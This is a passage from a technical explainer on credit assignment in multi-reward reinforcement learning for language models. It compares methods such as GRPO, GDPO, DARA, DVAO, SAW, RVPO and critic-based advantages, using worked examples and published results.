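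Keeping the reward vector doesn't help either when the two rewards are both 1 or both 0 in every rollout, because their advantages are then identical after any standardisation. In the text-to-SQL example, rollouts A and C earn both the execution reward and the result reward, and D earns neither. Without rollout B, the scores don't distinguish writing a query that runs from writing a correct one. Telling these apart requires either a rollout that earns one reward but not the other, or outside knowledge of which tokens each verifier checks.

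Small groups produce such coincidences by chance. With 13 independent decisions and four rollouts, about four of the 78 pairs of decisions vary in perfect step. Fresh samples soon break up these pairs. The coincidence lasts when the policy itself links two decisions, for example if every response that opens with a plan also checks its answer. Once the policy has written the plan, the check is almost certain, so the check's tokens have little room to change and nearly all of the update goes to the plan's tokens. This is correct for the current policy. But the policy never produces a plan without a check, so training can't reveal whether both are needed, and a useless habit can persist because it always accompanies a useful one. Zhang proves a harsher version for agents, in which an unrecorded state makes it impossible to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

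### One reward over a long response

A single reward causes the same kind of noise if the response is long. Suppose there are $T$ decisions and the only reward depends on the first. The first decision gets a noise-free update of $\tfrac14$. Each of the others gets $x_j x_1$, which is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ at random. Over the whole response, the useful part of the update has size $\tfrac14$ and the random part has variance $(T-1)/16$. The ratio of the useful part to the standard deviation of the random part is therefore $1/\sqrt{T-1}$, the same formula as before with length in place of the number of rewards. In a language model, the same weights produce every token, so noise from the irrelevant tokens also affects the relevant one.

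*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for real models by assuming that each token adds about the same variance to the gradient and ignoring covariance between tokens. The variance is then proportional to the length of the response. To check this, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer one maths question 128 times and measured how far each response's gradient for the last layer's attention weights lay from the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length, so the noise grows with the square root of length. A response of 10,000 tokens would have about ten times the noise of one with 100.

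Their remedy gives longer responses less weight. In its purest form, the weight is inversely proportional to length. They added it to DAPO, another variant of GRPO, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model reached 86.6% accuracy after 375 steps, while DAPO alone took 1,000. He and colleagues calculate that the method is unbiased by treating response lengths as fixed, but the lengths depend on the policy. If long responses are more often wrong, giving them less weight also changes what the policy learns. The method reduces the influence of the noisiest responses, but it still gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

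### Late rewards and rare success

Noise that grows with the square root of length slows learning moderately. Learning is much slower if the $K$ decisions earn a single point only when all of them are right, as in a proof that one false step invalidates. A rollout then succeeds with probability $p = 2^{-K}$, and the average update to each decision falls from $\tfrac14$ to $p/2$. Reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 takes $1/p - 2$ rollouts, which is 8,190 for 13 decisions, compared with 12 when the reward is the sum. Most groups of ordinary size would contain no success, so they would be inactive and produce no update.

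A longer response can therefore slow learning because it spreads the reward over more tokens and may also make success rarer. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates these two effects in an exactly solvable model. In the paper, spatial sparsity means that few actions earn a high reward, and temporal sparsity means that the reward arrives only after a sequence of actions.

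In their model, an agent chooses a velocity at each of $M$ time steps and tries to end up at a target in a space of $D$ dimensions. It receives a reward that falls off steeply with its final distance from the target, minus a small penalty for effort. While the agent's typical endpoint is far from the target, it almost never hits, and the pull toward the target is exponentially weak. With the effort penalty neglected, the time to learn is roughly

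$$t \;\propto\; \frac{e^{E_0/2}}{E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the squared starting distance, measured relative to the effective size of the target. If $E_0$ rises from 10 to 20, which means starting about 41% further away, learning takes about 74 times as long. A typical $E_0$ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so learning time grows exponentially with $D$. It doesn't depend on the number of time steps $M$.

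The late reward has a milder effect. Only the endpoint affects whether the agent hits the target, so the agent first learns to reach it and then straightens its path to save effort. The second phase is slower than the final approach to the target, but its rate also doesn't depend on the number of steps. Vastola and Rajan also find that if the agent explores widely while it is far from the target and narrows its exploration as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the starting distance rather than exponentially, although it remains exponential in $D$.

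They obtain this solution by making several simplifications. The agent commits to its whole sequence of velocities in advance, its policy is linear, and each time step has its own parameters, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every token. Every step also contributes equally to the endpoint, so there is no single decisive step to find. Most importantly here, they follow the average update over a very large number of episodes, which removes all noise. In the $K$-decision model, sharing a score slows learning only by adding noise. Their result therefore shows that a late reward need not slow average learning exponentially, but it doesn't show how many rollouts a learner needs to get close to that average.

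For language models the two kinds of sparsity are also hard to separate, because each additional token is another chance to make a mistake. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model that must produce one particular response of $N$ tokens, with $k$ options for each token. If the model already gives the correct response to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, learning it from outcome rewards takes on the order of $1/\alpha$ reward queries, ignoring factors that do not depend on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is no better than chance, that becomes $k^N$. With a process reward that checks the response after each token, it is $Nk$ instead. For ten tokens with ten options each, $k^N$ is ten billion and $Nk$ is one hundred.

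They also compared Qwen3-8B before and after its further training, on problems from MATH. The trained version was more likely to answer most of the problems correctly, but both versions failed completely on the hardest ones. That fits the theory, since outcome rewards can't reinforce a success that never occurs. But the theory assumes exactly one acceptable response per prompt. Most maths problems have many, so success is far less rare than $k^{-N}$.

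### Sparse information

The number of rewards a learner receives is a poor measure of how hard credit assignment will be. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out that adding the same constant to the reward at every step ends reward sparsity, because every step then brings a nonzero reward. But this doesn't change the best policy or give the learner any more information about how to find it. Rewarding each step by how close it comes to the goal also ends reward sparsity, and it does help the learner.

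The quantity they propose instead is the mutual information between actions and the total reward that follows:

$$\mathcal I(A;Z\mid S) = \mathbb E_{s,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $Z$ is the total reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of $Z$ shifts once we know which action the policy took. They call a problem information-sparse if this quantity is close to zero for every policy the learner might start with.

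In the $K$-decision model, a decision's own reward carries one bit about whether the decision was right. The sum of the rewards carries 0.31 bits about any one decision when there are three, 0.17 bits when there are five and 0.06 bits when there are 13. These figures assume the learner ignores the other decisions. If it knew whether each of the others was right, it could work out the remaining one from the sum. The all-or-nothing reward carries about 0.0001 bits about any one decision when there are 13.

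The sum of 13 such rewards isn't sparse in the everyday sense. It nearly always differs between rollouts, and since 13 is odd, no rollout's total equals the average of 6.5. But the sum carries little information about any one decision, so entangled rewards can be sparse in information even when the learner receives a usable score for every response. Arumugam and colleagues offer information sparsity as a way to describe the problem and leave open how a training algorithm should use it.

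### When a final score is nearly as good as step scores

If the noise comes partly from the update rule, a better method might recover the credit for each step from final scores alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. They consider offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of $n$ past runs and only the total reward of each. Their method fits a model of step rewards so that the predicted rewards in each run add up to the recorded total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any algorithm that expects them. The extra error from doing this is at most of the order

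$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward models under consideration and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The cost of having only final scores thus grows as a power of the length and not exponentially.

The condition concerns $C$, which measures how well the data cover the behaviour of interest. It is the largest ratio, across all states, actions and policies under consideration, of how often the policy takes the action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did. If each run in the data is 13 fair coin flips and the best policy always chooses heads, the best policy chooses heads twice as often at each step, so $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole runs would be 8,192, because fair flips produce 13 heads in a row in only one of every 8,192 runs on average.

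The small ratio may not seem enough, because a fitted model could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, and its totals would still match the data. Jia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that what follows a state doesn't depend on how the run reached it. If runs reach a state by many routes and leave it by many others, the data contain different combinations of earlier and later steps, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. The data lack this variety when two decisions always go right or wrong together.

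Language models usually lack it as well, because if the state is all the text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues observe that $C$ then becomes essentially the ratio for whole runs, which is 8,192 instead of 2 in the coin example. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak for token-by-token generation unless the data already contain runs much like the ones the policy ought to produce. It is more useful in fields like robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

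Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that when each step earns between 0 and 1 and each run gets only one label, the error is of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, a factor of $H$ larger than with step rewards. Error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so making up for that factor takes $H^2$ times as many runs. No algorithm can do better in general. They prove this using a problem with two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes entirely from compressing the rewards into one label.

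That result holds for rewards that add up. When a run earns its reward only if every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that any offline method may need on the order of $2^H$ runs, even with good coverage. So policy gradients are not the only methods that can need exponentially many runs when the reward is all-or-nothing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that even if a learner can fit a good reward model from a modest number of runs, it may have to query the model exponentially many times to find a response that scores well.

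In online learning, the policy generates its own data, as in GRPO, so the algorithm must also decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs at most about $H$ times as much data as learning from step rewards, provided that some fixed distribution of states and actions covers all the policies under consideration. The algorithm has to estimate the rewards and the values of actions together. If it first fitted a reward model and then used that model to guide exploration, as in the offline method, it could get stuck because its exploration might never correct the model's mistakes.

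Without good coverage, the gap can be exponential. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps, in which the rewards depend on $d$ features. With a reward after each step, a learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total, the number of episodes any learner needs grows exponentially with $d$. The gap arises because the total hides structure that a learner could see in the separate rewards. The length of the run can't explain it, since the delay is only one step.

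The form of the score matters too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divide each run into $m$ equal segments and suppose that the learner receives one label for each. When the label is a noisy sum of the rewards in the segment, the number of segments makes almost no difference to how fast the best algorithms learn. When it is a yes or no, with yes more likely the higher the sum, the loss during learning contains the factor

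$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can earn. If $H\,r_{\max}$ is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one label per run and about 7 with five. The reason is that the probability of a yes levels off near 100%, so a good run and an excellent one get the same label almost every time. They also considered segments of varying length, chosen to suit what happened in the run, and their bounds were best with equal ones.

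Experiments that vary only the share of process reward are a more direct test for language models. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used a weighted mixture of rewards for getting the final answer right and for matching the expected reasoning steps. Under both training recipes tested, rewarding only the final answer made models worse at abductive reasoning (working out what would explain an observation) than before training. A weight of 0.2 on the reasoning steps was enough to reverse the decline. This doesn't show how much of the damage came from noise, because a reward for the expected steps also provides information that a final score lacks about which reasoning to use.

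## Rewards that rarely vary, are already mastered or conflict

Rare success causes another problem for methods that compare rollouts for the same prompt. If all the rollouts in a group get the same score on a reward, that reward's advantage is zero for all of them, and the policy learns nothing from it. This happens both when a reward is too hard for the policy and when the policy has nearly mastered it.

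### How often a reward is active

Zheng and colleagues call a reward active in a group if it gives the rollouts different scores. Suppose each rollout earns a yes/no reward with probability $p$, independently of the others. A group of $G$ rollouts is inactive only if all of them succeed or all of them fail, so the probability that it is active is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Active groups, $G = 4$ | Active groups, $G = 16$ |
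|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 19% | 56% |

With groups of four rollouts, a reward that half the rollouts earn varies within a group nearly five times as often as one that 5% earn. A reward that 95% earn varies as rarely as one that 5% earn, because swapping successes and failures doesn't change whether the rewards in a group differ.

These figures hold only if all prompts are equally hard. If difficulty varies, the active share is lower. In the extreme case, all rollouts earn the reward on half the prompts and none do on the other half. The average success rate is then 50%, but the reward is never active.

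One remedy is to discard inactive groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full, as DAPO does with a single correctness reward. This works less well with several rewards because a group can be active for one and inactive for another. In their maths experiments, Zheng and colleagues keep a group if its summed reward varies. This rule keeps groups in which only the correctness reward varies and discards those in which the correctness and length rewards both vary but always add up to the same total.

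### Advantage energy

GDPO puts all the rewards on the same scale within a group, but it doesn't compensate a reward for being active in fewer groups. Zheng and colleagues measure this imbalance by a reward's advantage energy, which is the sum of its squared advantages over a batch. In an active group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared deviations from the mean add up to $(G-1)\sigma^2$ by the definition of the sample standard deviation. Therefore

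$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j^2 = \frac{\sum_j (r_j-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} = G-1,$$

however many of the rollouts earned the reward. In the text-to-SQL group, the format advantages are 0.50, 0.50, −1.50 and 0.50, and the result advantages are 0.87, −0.87, 0.87 and −0.87. The squares add up to 3 in both cases. An inactive group adds nothing, so a batch of $B$ groups, of which a share $\pi$ are active, has energy

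$$E = B\,\pi\,(G-1).$$

In a batch of 512 groups of four, a reward with a 50% success rate is active in about 448 groups and has an energy of 1,344. A reward with a 5% success rate is active in about 95 groups and has an energy of 285.

DARA (Density-Aware Reward Aggregation) corrects for this. Multiplying a reward's advantages by $w$ multiplies its energy by $w^2$, so matching the energy of the most active reward takes the square root of the ratio between their active shares. DARA caps this weight, at 5 in the maths experiments:

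$$w_k = \min\!\left(5,\ \sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_k}\right)$$

In the example, the rarer reward gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.875/0.185} \approx 2.2$. A reward that isn't active in any group keeps a weight of 1.

Rewards with equal energy don't necessarily contribute equally to learning. Zheng and colleagues show that if the rollouts' gradients fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, a reward's energy determines how much noise it adds to the update. A reward's weight multiplies its useful signal and its noise by the same factor, so raising the weight gives the reward's comparisons more influence relative to the other rewards without making them more reliable.

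The square root is also a compromise. If every active group pushes the policy about equally hard, the rarer reward's total push is 21% of the common one's before weighting. A weight of 2.2, roughly the square root of 4.7, raises this to 46%, and a weight of 4.7 would make them equal.

DARA has two versions: DARA-Sym applies the weight to all of a reward's advantages, and DARA-Asym applies it only to the positive ones. Suppose three of four responses are short enough and the fourth is correct but too long. The length advantages are 0.5 for the short responses and −1.5 for the long one. With a weight of 2.2, DARA-Sym turns these into 1.1 and −3.3, which strongly discourages a correct answer. DARA-Asym gives 1.1 and −1.5, so it still favours the short responses but adds no extra penalty for the long one.

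### Faster learning and its cost

Zheng and colleagues tested DARA on the same kinds of tasks as GDPO. In tool calling, the median format reward reached 0.8 at step 14 or 15 with DARA, at step 19 with GDPO and at step 34 with GRPO. After 60 steps, the smaller Qwen2.5 model produced the correct format about 96% of the time with either version of DARA, and at most 90% of the time with the other methods. By step 100, most of DARA's lead over GDPO had disappeared, with GDPO at 97.1% and the two versions of DARA at 97.6% and 97.9%.

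DARA also made it easier to add a reward. When Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for keeping the reasoning to 16 words, the rate of correct formatting fell from 97.1% to 94.4% with GDPO and by less than one percentage point with DARA.

Larger groups reduce the imbalance without reweighting. Suppose the 2,048 responses in a training step form 128 groups of 16 instead of 512 groups of four. The reward with a 5% success rate is then active in about 72 groups instead of 95, but each active group adds 15 units of energy instead of 3, so the total rises from 285 to about 1,075. The reward with a 50% success rate now has 1.8 times as much energy as this one, down from 4.7 times. In an experiment with group sizes from 4 to 32, all the methods learned the format sooner with larger groups. GDPO was slow and inconsistent with small groups but reliable with groups of 16 or 32, and DARA was the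 fastest at every size.

In the maths experiments, the 4,000-token length limit was the rarely active reward because the policy soon met it almost every time. GDPO and both versions of DARA brought 80% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's responses within the limit by step 20. Their results diverged only as the share approached 100%.

| Steps to 99% within the limit | GDPO | DARA-Asym | DARA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
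| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 111 | 66 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 142 | 56 | 50 |

DARA thus needed 41% to 65% fewer steps, but learning the length limit faster could reduce accuracy. After 50 steps, DARA-Sym was less accurate than GDPO by 2.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.5 points on DeepSeek-R1-7B. DARA-Asym was 0.5 points less accurate than GDPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.9 points more accurate on DeepSeek-R1-7B.

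Giving length a fixed weight of 5 from the start reduced accuracy more. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it lowered the accuracy of the asymmetric version from 48.0% to 46.8%, while the share of overlong responses fell from 4.2% to 3.1%. In the symmetric version, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 46.0% and the share of overlong responses hardly changed. DARA's weight for length reached the cap only after about 50 to 60 steps, when few groups still contained both short and overlong responses, and a large weight seems to harm accuracy less when it affects only a few groups.

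### When to raise a reward's weight and when to lower it

DARA raises the weight of both hard rewards and nearly mastered ones, because the active share doesn't distinguish between them. Other methods use different measures, which can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each reward by its standard deviation within the group, on the view that a larger spread means a stronger signal. They multiply GDPO's standardised advantages by these weights, after rescaling the weights to add up to one. But standardising has just divided each reward by the same standard deviation, so the two steps cancel:

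$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{std}_k}$$

The numerator is the weighted total minus its group average, as in GRPO. Rollouts with equal totals again get the same advantage, and the advantages in the text-to-SQL group are 0.63, 0, 0 and −0.63. The denominator makes the advantages smaller than GRPO's unless the rewards rise and fall together perfectly.

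DVAO also reintroduces two problems. A reward on a larger scale has more influence, which Jiang and colleagues avoid by keeping all rewards between 0 and 1. If only one reward varies in a group, its weight cancels, which is how the small prediction bonus came to dominate the training of the household-task agents.

In maths experiments by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 25.8% accuracy before training, 42.2% after training with DVAO and 13.4% after training with GDPO. With GDPO, 97.8% of responses stayed within the length limit, so the model had apparently learned to sacrifice accuracy for brevity. Standardising each reward separately can't explain the drop by itself, because the same method without GDPO's final batch step reached 38.8%. Other researchers have found no comparable collapse with GDPO, so the result may depend on details of this implementation.

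*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. For a yes/no reward with success rate $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls as success becomes more common. They argue that once the policy has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

They illustrate the problem with four rollouts. Only one succeeds on a hard reward, but it scores 0.05 below average on an easy, nearly mastered reward. Another fails on the hard reward and scores 0.05 above average on the easy one. GDPO converts the differences of 0.05 to −1.41 and 1.41, while success on the hard reward is worth 1.73 and failure −0.58. The first rollout totals 0.32 and the second 0.83, so the one that failed on the hard reward ranks higher.

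This argument is convincing for continuous scores, where a difference of 0.05 may mean nothing, but weaker for yes/no rewards, where each remaining failure is a real error. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts, so rewards that can be negative have to be shifted first. On a tool-calling benchmark, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the smaller Qwen2.5 model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the larger.

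SA-MRPO more directly reduces the influence of rewards that the policy has already mastered. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute each reward's saturation $s$, which measures how far its average has risen from its minimum ($s = 0$) toward its maximum ($s = 1$). They multiply the reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect.

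This can reverse the sign of an advantage. For example, a rollout with a format advantage of 1.5 and a correctness advantage of −0.87 has a total of 0.63 under GDPO before the batch step. If format is 95% saturated and correctness is 50% saturated, the total with $\gamma = 1$ is $0.05 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 0.87 \approx -0.36$. With these values, any $\gamma$ above 0.24 makes the total negative.

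Wang, Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, each based on one training run. They also name two weaknesses. The method doesn't stop the policy from getting worse at a reward it had mastered, and the gap between a reward and its maximum may overstate how much the policy can still improve. For example, if flawed reference answers keep the correctness reward below 60%, its weight never falls below 40% of the original with $\gamma = 1$, even after the policy has learned all it can.

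The next table gives the weight each method assigns to a yes/no reward's standardised advantage, relative to the weight it assigns when half the rollouts earn the reward.

| Method | What it measures | 5% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| DARA, groups of four | Share of active groups | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| DVAO, large groups | Spread within the group | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SAW | Spread divided by mean, over the batch | 4.4 | 0.23 |
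| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 1$ | Distance from the maximum | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Raising the weight of a rarely earned reward makes sense if the policy can learn to earn it and the verifier is reliable. But a verifier that passes 5% of bad responses by mistake produces the same statistics as a hard reward that the policy is beginning to earn. DARA, SAW and SA-MRPO would all amplify the verifier's errors. DVAO would give less weight to both these errors and real successes, and it favours a verifier that passes half of all responses at random.

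The right weight for a nearly mastered reward depends on how much the remaining failures matter. An answer a few tokens over a length limit usually does little harm, so lowering the weight is reasonable. A tool call with broken syntax doesn't work, and the last few unsafe answers may matter more than anything else in training. The success rate is 95% in all three cases, so a formula based on success rates would give them the same weight, and the developer has to decide how much each kind of failure matters.

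### When rewards disagree about a response

A response can be better than the rest of its group on one reward and worse on another. GDPO adds the two advantages, and they partly cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, consider such responses unreliable and leave them out of the update. Their hard filter drops every rollout that has both a positive and a negative advantage. A softer filter keeps a rollout if enough of its advantage survives the addition, which they measure as

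$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k |w_k A_k|}$$

and compare with a threshold, such as 0.8. Both versions also shrink the update for a prompt in proportion to the share of its rollouts that they drop.

In the text-to-SQL group, the hard filter keeps only A, because the others each have both positive and negative advantages. The ratio above is 0.07 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.65 for D, so the softer filter also keeps only A at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.5 it keeps D too. Dropping B and C makes little difference because their combined advantages were already close to zero, but dropping D removes the clearest example of what to avoid.

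The filter also removes the rollouts that show how the rewards differ. If two yes/no rewards both vary in a group, the hard filter keeps only rollouts that earned both or neither. No method can separate the effects of two decisions using only such rollouts, however many it collects. A method that assigned each reward to its own tokens would need the discarded rollouts, which earned one reward but not the other.

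*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of this information by comparing responses in pairs. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. For example, B dominates D because both have the right format but only B's query runs. The hard filter drops both rollouts even though this comparison is unambiguous. In one representative run, the average correctness reward late in training was 1.63 for GPDPO, 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO.

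Liu, Liu and colleagues find that conflicts between rewards are common. In tool calling they often occur mainly early in training and then fade, while conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness persist throughout. With two rewards for tool calling, the hard filter was 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the best baseline on three models, but these gains could be chance, because the standard deviation across its five runs was 1.6 to 5.0 points. With three rewards, the softer filter was the most accurate, again by a small margin.

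Zheng and colleagues trained several of these methods under the same conditions. The table gives each method's lead over GDPO in percentage points. The tool-calling figures are for accuracy after 100 steps, and the maths figures are for the share of responses after 50 steps that were both correct and within the length limit.

| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Maths, R1-1.5B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Maths, R1-7B |
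|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVAO | −1.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| DARA-Asym | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| DARA-Sym | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

No method is best on every test, and GD²PO performs almost the same as GDPO. DVAO's steady lead in maths is consistent with its formula, which ranks rollouts by their raw totals, as GRPO does. GRPO also beat GDPO on all three maths models. DVAO's poor result on the smaller tool-calling model may be due to the correctness reward, whose range is six times that of the format reward.

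Instead of discarding uneven responses, a method can mark them down. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object that a good score on one reward can make up for a serious failure on another. They replace the average of a rollout's standardised rewards $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ with a soft minimum, which is the advantage $A$ that satisfies

$$e^{-kA} = \frac{e^{-kZ_1} + \dots + e^{-kZ_M}}{M}.$$

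When $k$ is close to zero, $A$ is close to the ordinary average of the rollout's scores, and as $k$ grows, $A$ approaches the worst score. For small $k$, $A$ is approximately the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of the scores, so if two rollouts have the same average, the one with more uneven scores gets the lower advantage.

With $k = 1$, the four text-to-SQL rollouts get 0.61, −0.18, −0.61 and −0.91. The gap between B and C is 0.43, compared with 0.09 under a plain average. The correct query without tags now ranks far below the wrong query with tags, because fewer rollouts failed on format. The soft minimum penalises the failure that is most unusual in the group, which may not be the most serious one.

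RVPO also gives less credit to rare successes. If one rollout in 16 earns a hard reward, its standardised score on that reward is 3.75. If it scores 0 on a second reward, the plain average of the two scores is 1.88, while the soft minimum is 0.67. RVPO is therefore better suited to requirements that most responses already meet than to skills the policy has barely begun to learn.

Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on medical questions, where a judge model marked each answer against 5 to 17 criteria. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method and scored the results on HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers. After 300 steps, RVPO averaged 0.217 and GDPO averaged 0.042. Their best checkpoints averaged 0.254 and 0.207, so most of the final gap came from GDPO's decline late in training. GRPO reached 0.242 at its best when the judge gave each answer one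 overall score, so separate criteria added little here.

Because RVPO concentrates on the lowest scores, it can give too much weight to an unreliable verifier. When Montero and colleagues added random errors to one criterion's labels at a noise rate of 0.5, that criterion got 1.2 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.1 times under a strict minimum. They also found that the best value of $k$ depends on the number of rewards, the group size and how much the rewards conflict.

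When rewards overlap, GDPO counts the shared part twice, which needs a different correction. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces RDPO, which whitens the standardised rewards. The correlations between rewards change as the policy learns, so RDPO estimates them with a running average. It therefore reduces the overlap but is not guaranteed to remove it. In the paper's training runs, the average correlation was lower with RDPO than with GDPO.

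Olaleye and colleagues calculate when standard whitening turns the lower of two unequal weights negative. For weights $a > b > 0$, it does so once the correlation between the rewards exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 and 0.5, this happens at a correlation of 0.8, and with weights of 1 and 0.25, at 0.47. Beyond that point, the negative weight grows in size without limit as the correlation approaches one.

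### Easy rewards that crowd out hard ones

A reward can also dominate training because it is easy to earn. In the maths experiments of Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, the policy reached a nearly perfect score on the length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward dropped. Writing less is easier to learn than solving competition problems, and a policy can meet the length limit by cutting reasoning it needed.

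Giving the easy reward a smaller weight can have little effect unless the reduction is large. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 points, and the share wasn't always higher at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share.

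One likely reason is that in many groups the responses are all correct or all wrong, so only length varies. Any positive weight on the length reward then favours the shorter responses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight in such a group. A smaller weight can slow the policy's progress toward short answers, but the policy may still learn to give them within 500 steps.

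A different remedy is to change the reward itself. Liu and colleagues made the length reward conditional, so a response receives it only if it is both short and correct.

| Response | Total with the plain length reward | Total with the conditional one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

The plain reward scores a short wrong answer the same as a long correct one. The conditional reward removes this tie, and a policy gains nothing by being brief and wrong. With this change, the early drop in correctness during training was much smaller.

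| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but many more responses exceeded the length limit. We can't tell from the published figures whether more responses were both correct and within the limit. The share that were both must be between 52.9% and 53.1% with the plain reward, but could be from 45.4% to 57.7% with the conditional one, depending on how many of the overlong responses were correct. Some of the extra accuracy may come from letting the model reason for longer on hard problems.

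With the conditional reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses on both MATH and AIME, so a developer could use the weight to choose a balance between accuracy and length.

Conditioning also has drawbacks. If only 5% of responses are correct, the conditional length reward can be active in at most 19% of groups of four, however much the responses differ in length. Once nearly all responses are short, the conditional reward is almost identical to the correctness reward, so GDPO counts correctness twice. The developer may want that, but the conditional reward no longer provides a separate signal about length.

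Like every weight and filter above, a conditional reward changes only the single advantage that a response receives, which training still applies to all of the response's tokens. For example, if the developer of the text-to-SQL model triples the format weight, rollout C's advantage under GDPO falls from −0.13 to −3.13 before the batch step. This stronger penalty discourages the correct query as much as it discourages leaving out the tags.

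## Estimating a separate value for each reward

Methods with a critic, unlike GRPO and GDPO, can give each token in a response its own advantage. After each token, the critic predicts how much reward the full response will earn, and a token that lowers the prediction gets a negative advantage. A critic can predict only the total reward, or it can predict each reward separately.

### How a critic tells tokens apart

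Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected final reward given the text $s_t$ that precedes token $t$. When all the rewards arrive at the end, the simplest advantage is the change in the prediction from before the token to after it:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the last token, the actual reward replaces the prediction. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a critic computes its predictions for every position in a single pass over the response. The critic has to keep learning because the expected reward changes whenever the policy does.

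Suppose a critic could predict the three text-to-SQL rewards exactly. It might make these predictions for rollout B, which contains `>=` where the question calls for `>`.

| Text so far | Format | Query executes | Right result | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.95 | |
| Opening tags | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.15 | +0.20 |
| Table and columns | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.39 | +0.24 |
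| The operator `>=` | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.85 | −0.54 |
| Rest of the response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.15 |

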